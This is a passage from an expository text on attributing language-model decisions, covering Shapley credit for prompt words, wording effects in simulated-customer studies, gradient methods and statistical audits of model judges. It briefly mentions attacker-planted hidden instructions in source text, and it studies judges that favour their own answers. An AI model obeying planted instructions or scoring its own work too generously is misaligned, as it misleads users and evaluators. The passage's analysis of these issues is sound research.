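Removing a word from a sentence leaves something odd behind, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use a natural sentence as the reference. In their example, FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, gave a company's report of strong earnings for the quarter a score of 0.94. The score is the probability of a positive tone minus the probability of a negative one. The reference sentence, which mentions only a "financial statement" for the year, scored −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, they attributed 0.95 to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter".

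Chen and Guo also prove that if inserting a word never lowers the score in any context, its Shapley value with such a reference can't be negative. This requirement is sensible, but the removal effect also meets it, so it doesn't distinguish the two methods. A natural reference keeps most of the mixed sentences readable, but someone has to write it, and another neutral sentence could give different credits.

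### Wording edits beside a price change

Market researchers have begun to use language models as simulated customers, and the 2026 version of Mohammadi's audit tests what influences these customers' choices. In the main example, the model must choose by letter between Flight A, a five-hour trip for $200, and Flight B, a two-hour trip for $350. He ran this question and 15 variants on four open models, then did the same for hotels and smartphones. He read the probabilities directly, so none of the effects comes from sampling. In Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, even inserting four invisible characters after the question raised the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531.

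Mohammadi's edit game divides the effect of several edits to a complete prompt, measured against the original wording. Each edit is a player. Ten of them change only the presentation, for example by replacing "Flight" with "Option" or the comma after each price with a semicolon. The eleventh changes the price of Flight A by $150, so that the wording effects can be compared with the effect of a substantive change. Mohammadi ran all 2,048 combinations of the eleven edits.

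| Model | Price change | Largest single edit | Price change divided by all ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.88 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.51 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.42 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.74 | 0.32 | 4.2 |

The first two columns of numbers are the median sizes of the Shapley values, in log-odds, over the 16 flight questions, and the last is the median ratio. In Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the questions. Mohammadi concludes that wording can rival a substantive change in price. This is true of the ten edits combined, but the comparison adds their sizes regardless of direction, so two edits that cancel each other both count in full. A typical single edit had a much smaller effect than the price change in every model.

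The wording also changed the effect of the price. Raising the price of Flight A lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. The effect of some edits changed sign depending on which other edits were present. Putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of the ten, so its Shapley value of −0.08 describes neither case.

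These shifts would affect a market researcher's conclusions. Mohammadi used the answers to all 16 questions to estimate how much each model would pay to save an hour of travel. The estimate for Muse Glimmer ranged from about $47 to $86 across the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. The estimates for the other three models varied less; for Gemma 4 31B, for instance, they ranged from $44 to $57.

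### Credit for every word

The word game divides the answer to one prompt among the prompt's words. Its players are the 49 pieces of the flight question. Most pieces are single words, but each price or travel time is also one piece. An underscore replaces each word absent from a coalition. The players can form about 563 trillion coalitions, so Mohammadi estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the players, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question.

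He summarises the result as the attribute share, which is the total size of the credits for the prices and travel times divided by the total size of all credits. For Muse Glimmer's answer to the main flight question, the share was 11.2% (95% interval 9.8% to 12.4%). The largest credit, −1.30, went to the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with a letter.

| Part of the prompt | Alone | Shapley value | Removal effect |
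|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | +0.25 | +0.19 | +1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | +0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.25 | −0.03 | +1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | +0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." (instruction) | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "B:" (label of Flight B) | −3.88 | −0.95 | −1.75 |
| "or" (instruction) | −0.12 | −0.72 | −3.06 |

Positive numbers favour "A". The removal effects of the prices and times are several times as large as their Shapley values, and all four removal effects are in the direction one would expect of a customer. The Shapley values are smaller because they average over many prompts in which most words are underscores, where "$350" on its own means little. The Shapley value of "$350" even has the opposite sign to its removal effect.

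The median attribute share over the 16 flight questions was 8.6% in Muse Glimmer, 19.1% in Qwen, 26.3% in Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% in Gemma 4 31B. The attribute share was below half in all 192 word games on the three products.

### Why a low share does not mean that the model ignores prices

In 10 of the 16 flight questions, one flight is better in price or time and no worse in the other. All four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9. Models that ignored prices and times could not do this.

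Part of the explanation is that the prices and times are only four of the 49 players, so they would get 8.2% of the credit if every player received an equal share. They also push the decision in opposite directions in the main flight question, where the model is nearly evenly split between the options.

The credits also depend on the reference, which here is the prompt of underscores. Mohammadi publishes all 49 credits for Muse Glimmer's answer, and they add up to about −3.4. The log-odds for the full prompt was −0.25, so the reference must have had a log-odds of about +3.1, or a probability of roughly 0.96 for "A". The word game's credits therefore account for a shift from near-certain "A" to a slight preference for "B". Restoring only the final "B." reverses the reference's preference for "A", so much of that word's credit probably comes from mentioning "B" at all.

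If the researcher instead used the same question about two identical flights as the reference, only the prices and times that differ could receive credit, and the attribute share would be 100%. This comparison would explain why the model treats these two flights differently, while the underscore reference shows how the whole text produces an answer.

Mohammadi tested other replacements on Qwen. Using nothing or random tokens instead of underscores left the median share between 19.4% and 24.6%. (How he grouped words into players mattered more, as discussed in the section on comparing contributions.) But the credits of individual pieces were less stable, and only 71% to 75% kept the same sign. The evidence is therefore stronger for the share of a group of words than for the credit of any one word in it.

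High credit also doesn't show which words are risky to rephrase. Within each flight question, Mohammadi ranked the ten edits by their effect and by the credit of the words they touched. The median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07 to 0.27, depending on the model. Researchers have to test a new wording to know whether it would change the answer.

### A price cue in 1,024 wordings

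The word "only" in "costs only $200" is meant to make the price look small. Adding it to the original flight question raised the probability that Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 wordings of the question. The probability of the cheaper flight fell in 429 wordings, rose in 347 and stayed the same in 248, with an average effect of −0.01 log-odds. Testing just the original wording would have shown a framing effect that many equivalent wordings reverse.

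In the word game, adding "only" to the prompt lowered the $200 price's credit from 0.19 to 0.07, and "only" itself received 0.07. Some of the credit therefore moved from the price to the cue that was supposed to emphasise it.

Other framing effects were more consistent, though not in the intended direction. "Only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings for Gemma 4 31B and in 994 for Gemma 4 12B. In Muse Glimmer, changing the price of Flight B to "as much as $350" should have made the cheaper flight more attractive, but it lowered that flight's probability in every wording. So some framing effects depend on the surrounding wording and others don't. But the 1,024 wordings are all combinations of the same ten small edits, so even an effect that appears in all of them might disappear in a question written from scratch.

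### A persona with almost no credit

Researchers often begin a prompt by describing the customer the model should simulate. In Gemma 4 12B, adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a drop of about 2.1 in log-odds, but the sentence received only about 1% of the credit. The attribute share rose from 21.2% to 33.5% when the sentence was added.

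These results are compatible because the persona mainly changes how the model responds to other words. Shapley's rule splits such interactions among all the players involved, and the persona sentence can have little effect in the many coalitions where most of the question is missing. Its effects may also go in different directions and cancel out.

A more specific persona, a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices, raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight to almost 1 but received only 12.6% of the credit. Across all 16 flight questions, no persona's median credit exceeded 8% for any model. A persona's low credit is therefore not evidence that the simulated customer would have chosen the same flight without it.

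### Anchoring, measured in two ways

Credit and behaviour can also seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel, then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

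Valencia-Clavijo put similar questions to six small, older models. Each prompt had four fields: the scene with the wheel, a question asking whether the percentage was above or below the number, a request for an estimate, and the number itself. He computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and used the probability-weighted average of the answers as the model's estimate. The behavioural effect is the estimate after the high number minus the estimate after the low one.

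Four fields have only 16 subsets, so he could calculate exact Banzhaf values. For each of the 101 answers, he measured how much the number field contributed to the log-probability of that answer, then averaged these contributions. The attribution effect is this average for the high number minus the average for the low one.

His Anchoring Bias Sensitivity Score combines the two effects. For each question,

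score = r × [ w₁ × (change in estimate / 100) + w₂ × tanh(change in credit) ] + 0.15c

The function tanh compresses the change in credit to between −1 and 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ range from 0 to 1 and are larger when a statistical test gives a smaller p-value. The factor r, between 0.5 and 1, reflects two further tests. If both effects have enough statistical support, c is +1 when their directions agree and −1 when they don't. Otherwise c is 0. A model's score is the sum over ten questions. The mean changes in the table below come from his results for the individual questions.

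| Model | Mean change in estimate (percentage points) | Questions where the credit rose | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | +24.3 | 9 of 10 | 9.83 |
| Phi-2 | +5.6 | 9 of 10 | 5.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | +22.4 | 7 of 10 | 4.60 |
| GPT-2 | +10.6 | 7 of 10 | 2.89 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | +21.4 | 6 of 10 | 1.32 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | +7.4 | 2 of 10 | −1.95 |

All six models were anchored on average, and GPT-Neo's estimate rose on every question. But the credit given to the number fell on eight of the ten questions, which gave GPT-Neo a negative score. Falcon's estimates moved almost four times as far as Phi-2's, but Falcon ranks three places lower. Llama-2's estimate rose by 53 points on one question while the credit fell, and it fell by 6 points on another while the credit rose.

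Valencia-Clavijo concludes that behaviour and attribution capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity. The two can differ simply because his attribution effect averages the change in log-probability over all 101 answers, and so doesn't distinguish high answers from low ones. Suppose the high number doubles the probability of every answer above 50% and halves the probability of every answer below it. The estimate rises, but that average is zero. If the number instead makes the model more likely to answer with any percentage, all 101 log-probabilities rise and the estimate may not change. Calculating the Banzhaf values on the estimate itself would avoid the mismatch.

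The composite score is therefore a poor ranking of how strongly these models anchor. The attribution term can also be much larger than the behavioural one. On one question, Phi-2's estimate rose by 2.1 points, which adds 0.02 before weighting, while its change in credit adds 0.85. Valencia-Clavijo also acknowledges that the 101 answers to a prompt are not independent observations, which weakens the p-values on which the weights are based.

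### When the answers are sampled

Mohammadi and Valencia-Clavijo could read probabilities from open models. With a closed model, a researcher often has to sample answers instead. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that this sampling can break the efficiency axiom.

In the loan example, v(a) has a plus sign in the income's credit and a minus sign in the letter's, so it should cancel in the total. But if the researcher samples it separately for each credit and gets 1.2 for the income's and 0.8 for the letter's, the credits become 2.1 and 1.1, which add up to 3.2 instead of 3.

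Storing one result for each coalition and reusing it solves this problem. With a stored v(a) of 1.2, the credits are 2.1 and 0.9, which add up to 3 again. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging several fresh samples at each use makes the credits steadier but does not restore efficiency. Sampling each coalition several times and storing the average makes the credits steadier and also restores efficiency.

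Stored results make the credits add up, but they don't remove the noise. The stored answers with and without a word can differ by chance even if the word has no effect on the model, and the word will receive credit for that difference. Naudot and colleagues prove the null-player axiom only for a word whose addition never changes the measured results. Repeating the whole calculation with new samples would show how much of the credit is stable.

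Storage also cuts the number of model calls, from 10,240 to 1,024 for a prompt with ten parts. Removing one part at a time needs only 11. As a compromise, Naudot and colleagues also tried computing Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring parts, keeping everything outside it in place, and then sliding the window along. With a window of three, ten parts need at most 64 calls. With this method, the credits no longer have to add up, and two parts with identical roles can receive different credit because they belong to different windows.

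They compared these methods on lists of symptoms from which GPT-4.1-mini suggested a disease. The value of a coalition was the similarity in meaning between the model's answer to those symptoms and its answer to the full list. The stored version stayed closest to the freshly sampled Shapley values, removal effects fluctuated most, and the sliding window was in between. This comparison shows how well the methods agree, not whether any of them finds the symptoms that led to the diagnosis. The similarity can also change when the model only rewords the same diagnosis.

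### A simple model of the model

Long prompts need a cheaper method. In 2024, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, introduced one for finding which sentences of a source text led to a statement in a model's answer. They remove a random selection of sentences, measure the log-odds of the original statement, and repeat this with other selections. Then they fit a linear equation:

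log-odds of the statement ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the sentences still present

Each weight is the credit assigned to one sentence. The equation is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the language model's behaviour on this one prompt.

The weights are closely related to Banzhaf values. Each sentence is present in half of the random selections, independently of the others. With enough selections, an ordinary regression weight is therefore the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it, which is the Banzhaf value.

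In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 selections to score 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 measurements, so they used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. This assumption held well in their news summaries and question-answering tasks. Two sentences accounted for most of the example statement, and removing both had about the same effect as their separate effects added together.

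On Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models, 32 selections were enough for the method to match or beat removing sentences one at a time. When an attacker had planted hidden instructions in the source text, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Attention weights, which describe how strongly a model's layers draw on each token, performed almost as well as the surrogate on Llama but poorly on Phi.

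The assumption is less safe when a decision combines many small pieces of evidence, as with a loan file that has twenty relevant fields. LASSO could set several small but real influences to zero. A linear surrogate also can't represent the interaction between the income and the employer's letter, except by spreading it over their two weights. Testing the equation on removals that weren't used to fit it would reveal either problem.

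### Gradients

Gradient methods leave the prompt intact. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The gradient measures how quickly the answer's score changes as these numbers change slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every token, so the amount of computation barely depends on the number of players. These methods require access to the model's internals.

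The simplest version, input times gradient, multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds the results. This estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays the same throughout. The assumption fails when the prompt contains more than enough evidence for the decision. The gradient is then close to zero, so an important token can look irrelevant.

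Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slope at many points between a reference and the actual input, so that the credits add up to the difference in score between the two. Chen and Guo consider it less suitable for text because words are discrete. A point halfway between the embedding of "strong" and that of a neutral word may not correspond to any word, and the model's response there may be a poor guide to how it treats real sentences.

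Newer methods try to make better use of the model's internal information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines gradients with attention, so that a token gets credit when the model draws on it and when what it supplies affects the answer. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) trace how tokens influence a single answer, the whole set of next-token probabilities, or the model's uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, the last two versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

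These advantages may depend on the kind of text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces the answer's score backward through the layers to the input tokens, and compares this method with gradient, attention and other approaches on Llama-3.1-8B. On film reviews, where many words convey the sentiment, all the competing methods became much less accurate. Loan files and essays also spread their evidence over many words, so a developer who uses gradients to explain such decisions should check a sample by removing the highest-scoring parts.

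## How much of a model judge's score comes from the text it judges?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the facts that a decision should rest on because they wrote the résumés or set the ticket prices themselves. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, such as essays or other models' answers. Its decisions should rest on the quality of the texts, which nobody knows in advance. If a judge gives an essay 600 points out of 1,000, the essay may be mediocre, the judge may give low scores in general, or it may mark down the essay's style. Researchers therefore have to estimate the quality of the texts together with the judge's scoring tendencies, or collect human ratings for comparison.

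### A measurement model, term by term

One approach is to give the same texts to several judges. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, have a panel of models choose between two answers, A and B. The judges choose once under ordinary conditions and again after a change, such as printing the answers in the opposite order or making the marking instructions stricter. Apart from random error, the log-odds (or logit) that a judge prefers A is

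logit(p) = a·q + b + d + k

- **q** is the panel's shared preference for A over B on this item.
- **a** is the judge's responsiveness, or how strongly its choices follow that shared preference. It is always positive.
- **b** is the judge's standing lean toward A, which is the same for every item.
- **d** is the shift that a changed condition causes in the whole panel.
- **k** is the judge's own extra shift under that condition. Both d and k are zero in the original condition.

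After a change of order, p still refers to the same answer, which now comes second. A pull toward the first position therefore raises b, and then appears in d + k as a negative shift of twice the size. Here are two invented judges who both have such a pull, with q = 0.8:

| | Judge 1 (a = 1.5) | Judge 2 (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| a·q | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| b | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Log-odds of A, original order | 1.4 (p = 0.80) | 1.0 (p = 0.73) |
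| d | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| k | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Log-odds of A, reversed order | 1.0 (p = 0.73) | −0.2 (p = 0.45) |

Judge 2 changes its choice when the order changes because it responds weakly to quality and strongly to position. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.2 and 0.4, the a·q terms.

Doubling every q and halving every a gives the same predictions, so the judgments alone can't determine the scale of q, and Ba and colleagues set it by convention. They also use penalties that pull a toward 1 and the other terms toward 0, so a judge gets a large k of its own only if its choices clearly differ from the panel's. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single judge given several wordings of the prompt. Each wording distorts the scores in its own way, but the text being judged stays the same, so two or more wordings are enough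 to estimate the text's quality according to that judge.

The main limitation is that q measures consensus rather than truth. On the five benchmarks Ba and colleagues used, the majority vote of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. If every judge on a panel prefers long answers, the model includes that preference in q.

### Self-preference

Human ratings provide a measure of quality from outside the panel. This is especially important for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself, because a good model may give its own answers high scores simply because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit this equation:

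judge's score = constant + leniency + β × human score + γ × (own text) + λ × (text from the same model family)

The equation also includes a constant for each quality that the judges rate. Leniency and β differ between judges, and γ is the self-preference. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a text with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge that wrote it and 0.40 from the same judge if a model from another family wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted "gold" judgment of the text from the judge's score. This also reduces the effect of differences in quality, but it can make a generally lenient judge look self-preferring.

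Nine models answered 596 prompts. The same models and three human raters then scored the answers on qualities such as completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

Errors in the human ratings could explain part of this pattern. Suppose that a judge follows true quality exactly and has no self-preference, but that noise in the human scores lowers the estimated β from 1 to 0.6. If the judge's own answers are better than the others by 0.5 points, the regression explains only 0.3 of that difference and assigns the remaining 0.2 to γ. Strong models would then seem to favour themselves and weak ones to disfavour themselves, which is roughly what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found, although GPT-3.5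 Turbo doesn't fit. The concern is realistic here because the human raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (All three raters still gave the same score 81% of the time. Alpha can be low despite this when most scores are alike.)

A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than the wrong answer of a similarly capable model. Using a stronger judge does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found across 20 models that greater capability was often unrelated to low self-preference, or even negatively related to it.

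Low responsiveness can also look like self-preference. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models judge one another on general conversation. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first, but the panel ranked it last. The researchers consider this consistent with self-preference. But Qwen's average scores for the five models were all between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, so it hardly distinguished between them. On a second benchmark, about mental health support, it ranked itself last by a wide margin. Low responsiveness (a small *a*) explains both results better than strong self-preference (a large γ).

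### Estimating self-preference and length bias together

Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what any gain in quality justifies. It can look like self-preference. If a judge adds 0.3 to its rating for every extra hundred words, and its own answers are typically 200 words longer than other models', it will appear to favour itself by 0.6. Measuring only one of these biases isn't enough to distinguish them.

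Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, handle such problems with Bayesian generalised linear models. A generalised linear model adds up effects on a hidden scale and then converts the sum into the kind of answer the judge gives. For scores from 1 to 10, it estimates nine cutpoints on the hidden scale, and a sum between the third and fourth cutpoints produces a score of 4. For choices between two texts, it converts the sum into a probability, as in the loan example. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate self-preference and length bias in separate examples, but one equation can hold both:

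hidden score = constant + judge + author + (judge × author) + slope of the judge × length

The judge term is severity, a judge's tendency to score everything low or high. The author term is the average quality of the model that wrote the text. The judge × author term shows whether a judge scores a particular author higher than the judge's severity and the author's quality predict, so it contains any self-preference. Each judge's slope shows how much that judge rewards length. The analysis is Bayesian, so the researcher starts with a range of plausible values for every term and narrows it using the scores. The judges' slopes share a distribution, so the estimate for a judge with few scores also uses information from the other judges' scores.

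All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so its examples illustrate the method but don't measure bias in real judges. In one example, three graders agreed about the quality of answers less than would be expected by chance. Agreement rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity from the model, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how high to score rather than which answers were better.

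In the length example, a positive slope may reflect quality, because the longer of two answers might be more complete and the equation accounts only for which models wrote them. Dubois and colleagues, however, take the slope as a sign that the judge chooses longer answers whatever their quality. The same equation also gives a slope for the human grader, and the difference between the judge's slope and the human's is better evidence of bias.

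### Dividing the variance of essay scores

Generalisability theory, which researchers developed for human tests, is a way to estimate how much a score would change with another acceptable judge, prompt or run. It divides the variance of scores into components for the texts, the judges, the prompts and their interactions.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough application to model judges. Sunkavalli set the main analyses before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

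| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |

By this measure, about 60% of the variance came from the essays and their topics. This only approximates the share due to quality, because the effect of a stylistic preference common to all twelve judges counts as a difference between essays. The shares also depend on the sample, as Lewontin warned. Sunkavalli chose essays from the whole range of human scores. The judges' share would be larger if the essays came from a class of students who all write about equally well.

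The 16.7% reflects differences in the judges' severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores, and the other eleven judges scored below them, by as much as 189 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they came from essay-correction websites, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on them. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, whereas the most lenient and most severe model judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with one pair of humans exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the model judges.

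Judges are usually checked by correlating their scores with human scores, but correlation can't detect a constant offset. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge. Scoring more essays doesn't help either. Zhu and colleagues show that averaging over more texts reduces random noise, but only adding judges reduces the error from the choice of judge. In their conversation benchmark, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model 51% of the time. Rotating five judges across the answers reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls.

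### Severity that changes with quality

Subtracting each judge's average severity would not solve the problem in the Brazilian data, because the judges' severity varied with the quality of the essay. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below.

Part of this is regression to the mean, a statistical artefact. Human scores contain errors, so the essays with the highest scores include some that the human rater overrated, and any other rater would tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli checked for this using the English essays, which had two independent human ratings. He grouped the essays by the first rating and compared the judges' scores with the second. On two of the four sets of essays, all eleven judges still became harsher relative to the human as quality rose. On another set they did not, and on the last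 the pattern reversed. The effect is real but depends on the task, and the Brazilian figures probably overstate it.

Calibration reduced the judges' errors, but not enough for pass/fail decisions. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average offset and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, calibration cut the share of all essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The remaining errors come largely from the judge × essay component, which a constant correction can't remove.

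### Judges and prompting strategies

A judge's severity can also depend on its instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies, such as asking for reasoning first or giving example scores. Four open models produced about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5 for texts in 27 languages. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and their interaction for 5.6%.

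The interaction between strategy and judge is larger than the strategy's own effect because the same change can have opposite effects on different judges. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Averaging over the judges would hide most of these changes.

These shares are not comparable with the 16.7% in the essay audit. Most of the texts were human-written references of uniformly high quality, so many scores were near the maximum and had little room to vary. Pooling the tasks also hides large differences between them, with the judge accounting for 43.8% of the variance for summaries but 0.6% for translations. Part of the interaction probably comes from Gemma 3, which gave very low scores under the plainest prompt (2.29 for question answering) but not under the other strategies.

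### Why a reliable judge can still be biased

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. A bias can repeat too, so it can pass every reliability check. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) demonstrates this with simulated scores for 120 short requests written by learners of English. Three simulated judges rated each request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Kishore also simulated human raters, but made only the judges reward longer requests.

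Repeated runs of the same judge and wording agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. The generalisability coefficient was lower because it also treats differences between judges and wordings as errors:

coefficient = variance between texts / (variance between texts + error variance) = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74

Using five runs raises the coefficient only to 0.78, whereas averaging one run from each judge and wording raises it to 0.93. These averages correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings and had almost the same mean, so the panel passed the usual tests.

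Kishore subtracted the human rating from the panel's rating, regressed the difference on length, and found that the length bias was still there. Every extra 9.5 words (one standard deviation) added 0.23 points that the human raters hadn't given. The bias had gone undetected because all three judges shared it. It widened the gap between the scores of long and short requests, which increased the "variance between texts" and so raised the coefficient. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the panel more reliable but wouldn't reduce the bias.

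Low reliability can be equally misleading. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A common reliability statistic, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the answer key. The key contains no errors, so the mediocre value reflected the set of answers and not the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Comparing the judge with the key did reveal its errors, which were almost all lenient. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

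### Which qualities predict a verdict

To find out what a judge rewards, researchers can have it compare responses on individual qualities as well as overall. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response in a pair and, for each of 87 attributes such as correctness, empathy or verbosity, the response that had more of it. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, with the responses in both orders, and kept only the comparisons that came out the same both times. Asking separately helps limit the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences every rating. In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring each aspect of an essay in its own call roughly halved this effect.

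Cao and colleagues then predicted each judge's verdicts from its own attribute comparisons:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × which response has more of the attribute)

The equation predicted about 82% of verdicts for 19 judges, excluding two whose attribute comparisons depended heavily on order. The table shows some results for all 21. It shows weights without their signs, and a weight of 1 is the average size for an attribute. The last column covers pairs of judges that chose different winners, where random answers would agree half the time.

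| Attribute | Size of weight | Comparisons with a clear difference | Agreement on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 13% | 92% |
| Correct final answer | 3.9 | 35% | 66% |
| Quality of strategy | 3.0 | 54% | 68% |
| Following instructions | 2.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Confidence | 0.8 | 47% | 84% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 65% | 93% |

Substance therefore counts for much more than style in a single comparison. But responses differ in verbosity five times as often as in harmfulness. Multiplying each weight by how often it applies gives about 0.5 for verbosity and 0.7 for harmfulness, so the two may have similar influence over the whole collection. The weights are less certain for attributes that often occur together, such as verbosity and detail, because the regression can attribute the effect of one to the other.

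The judges weighted the attributes differently. When Cao and colleagues used the same majority view of the attributes in every judge's equation, following instructions had the largest positive weight for Gemma 4 31B and formatting had the largest for Mistral 24B. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Cao and colleagues conclude that model judges mostly agree on the attributes of the texts they compare but weight those attributes differently. The evidence for different weights is good, since each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from separate halves of the data. The evidence for agreement on attributes is weaker. Judges that chose different winners agreed least about correctness and strategy, which are among the attributes with the largest weights. The high overall agreement also depends on discarding comparisons whose results changed with the order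 of the texts. Without that filter, 19 judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed on the winner (76.7%).

### When length or confidence is part of quality

A positive weight on length may reflect quality rather than bias. A longer answer may include a step or useful example that a shorter one leaves out, and in Kishore's task a polite request often needs extra words to explain the reason for it. The simulated human ratings also rose with length, though less strongly than the panel's (a correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.56). Removing every effect of length from the scores would therefore remove some real differences in quality. The part of the panel's length effect that exceeds the effect in the human ratings is more likely to be bias, provided the human raters don't overvalue length themselves.

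Experiments can separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its content. A researcher can lengthen one copy of an answer by repeating its points in other words and another by adding a relevant fact. A judge that scores the first copy above the original has a length bias. Scoring the second copy higher may be correct, though an extra fact is a fault if the user asked for one sentence.

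Model judges may also understand verbosity differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People seem to mean something other than length by the word, perhaps saying more than necessary. A judge told to penalise verbosity could therefore penalise answers that are long for good reason.

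A confident tone is appropriate when a claim is true and well supported, but harmful when it is wrong, so a fair test changes only the tone and keeps the claim and its evidence the same. In *JudgeProfile*, calibration (how well confidence fits the evidence) had more than twice the weight of confidence itself. This is encouraging, but the judges also rated the calibration, and a judge that believes a false claim may rate a confident statement of it as well calibrated.

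The choice of reference labels can determine whether a judge's preference for longer answers looks like an error. The more verbose response was preferred 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset but only 27% of the time in the PPE Best-of-K dataset. An AI produced Nectar's labels, so they may contain the bias that a researcher wants to measure. Cao and colleagues corrected judges by fitting new attribute weights to each dataset, which raised average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Fitting the weights to Nectar could make a judge prefer long answers while raising its measured accuracy on Nectar.

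## Can the sources of a decision be found inside the model?

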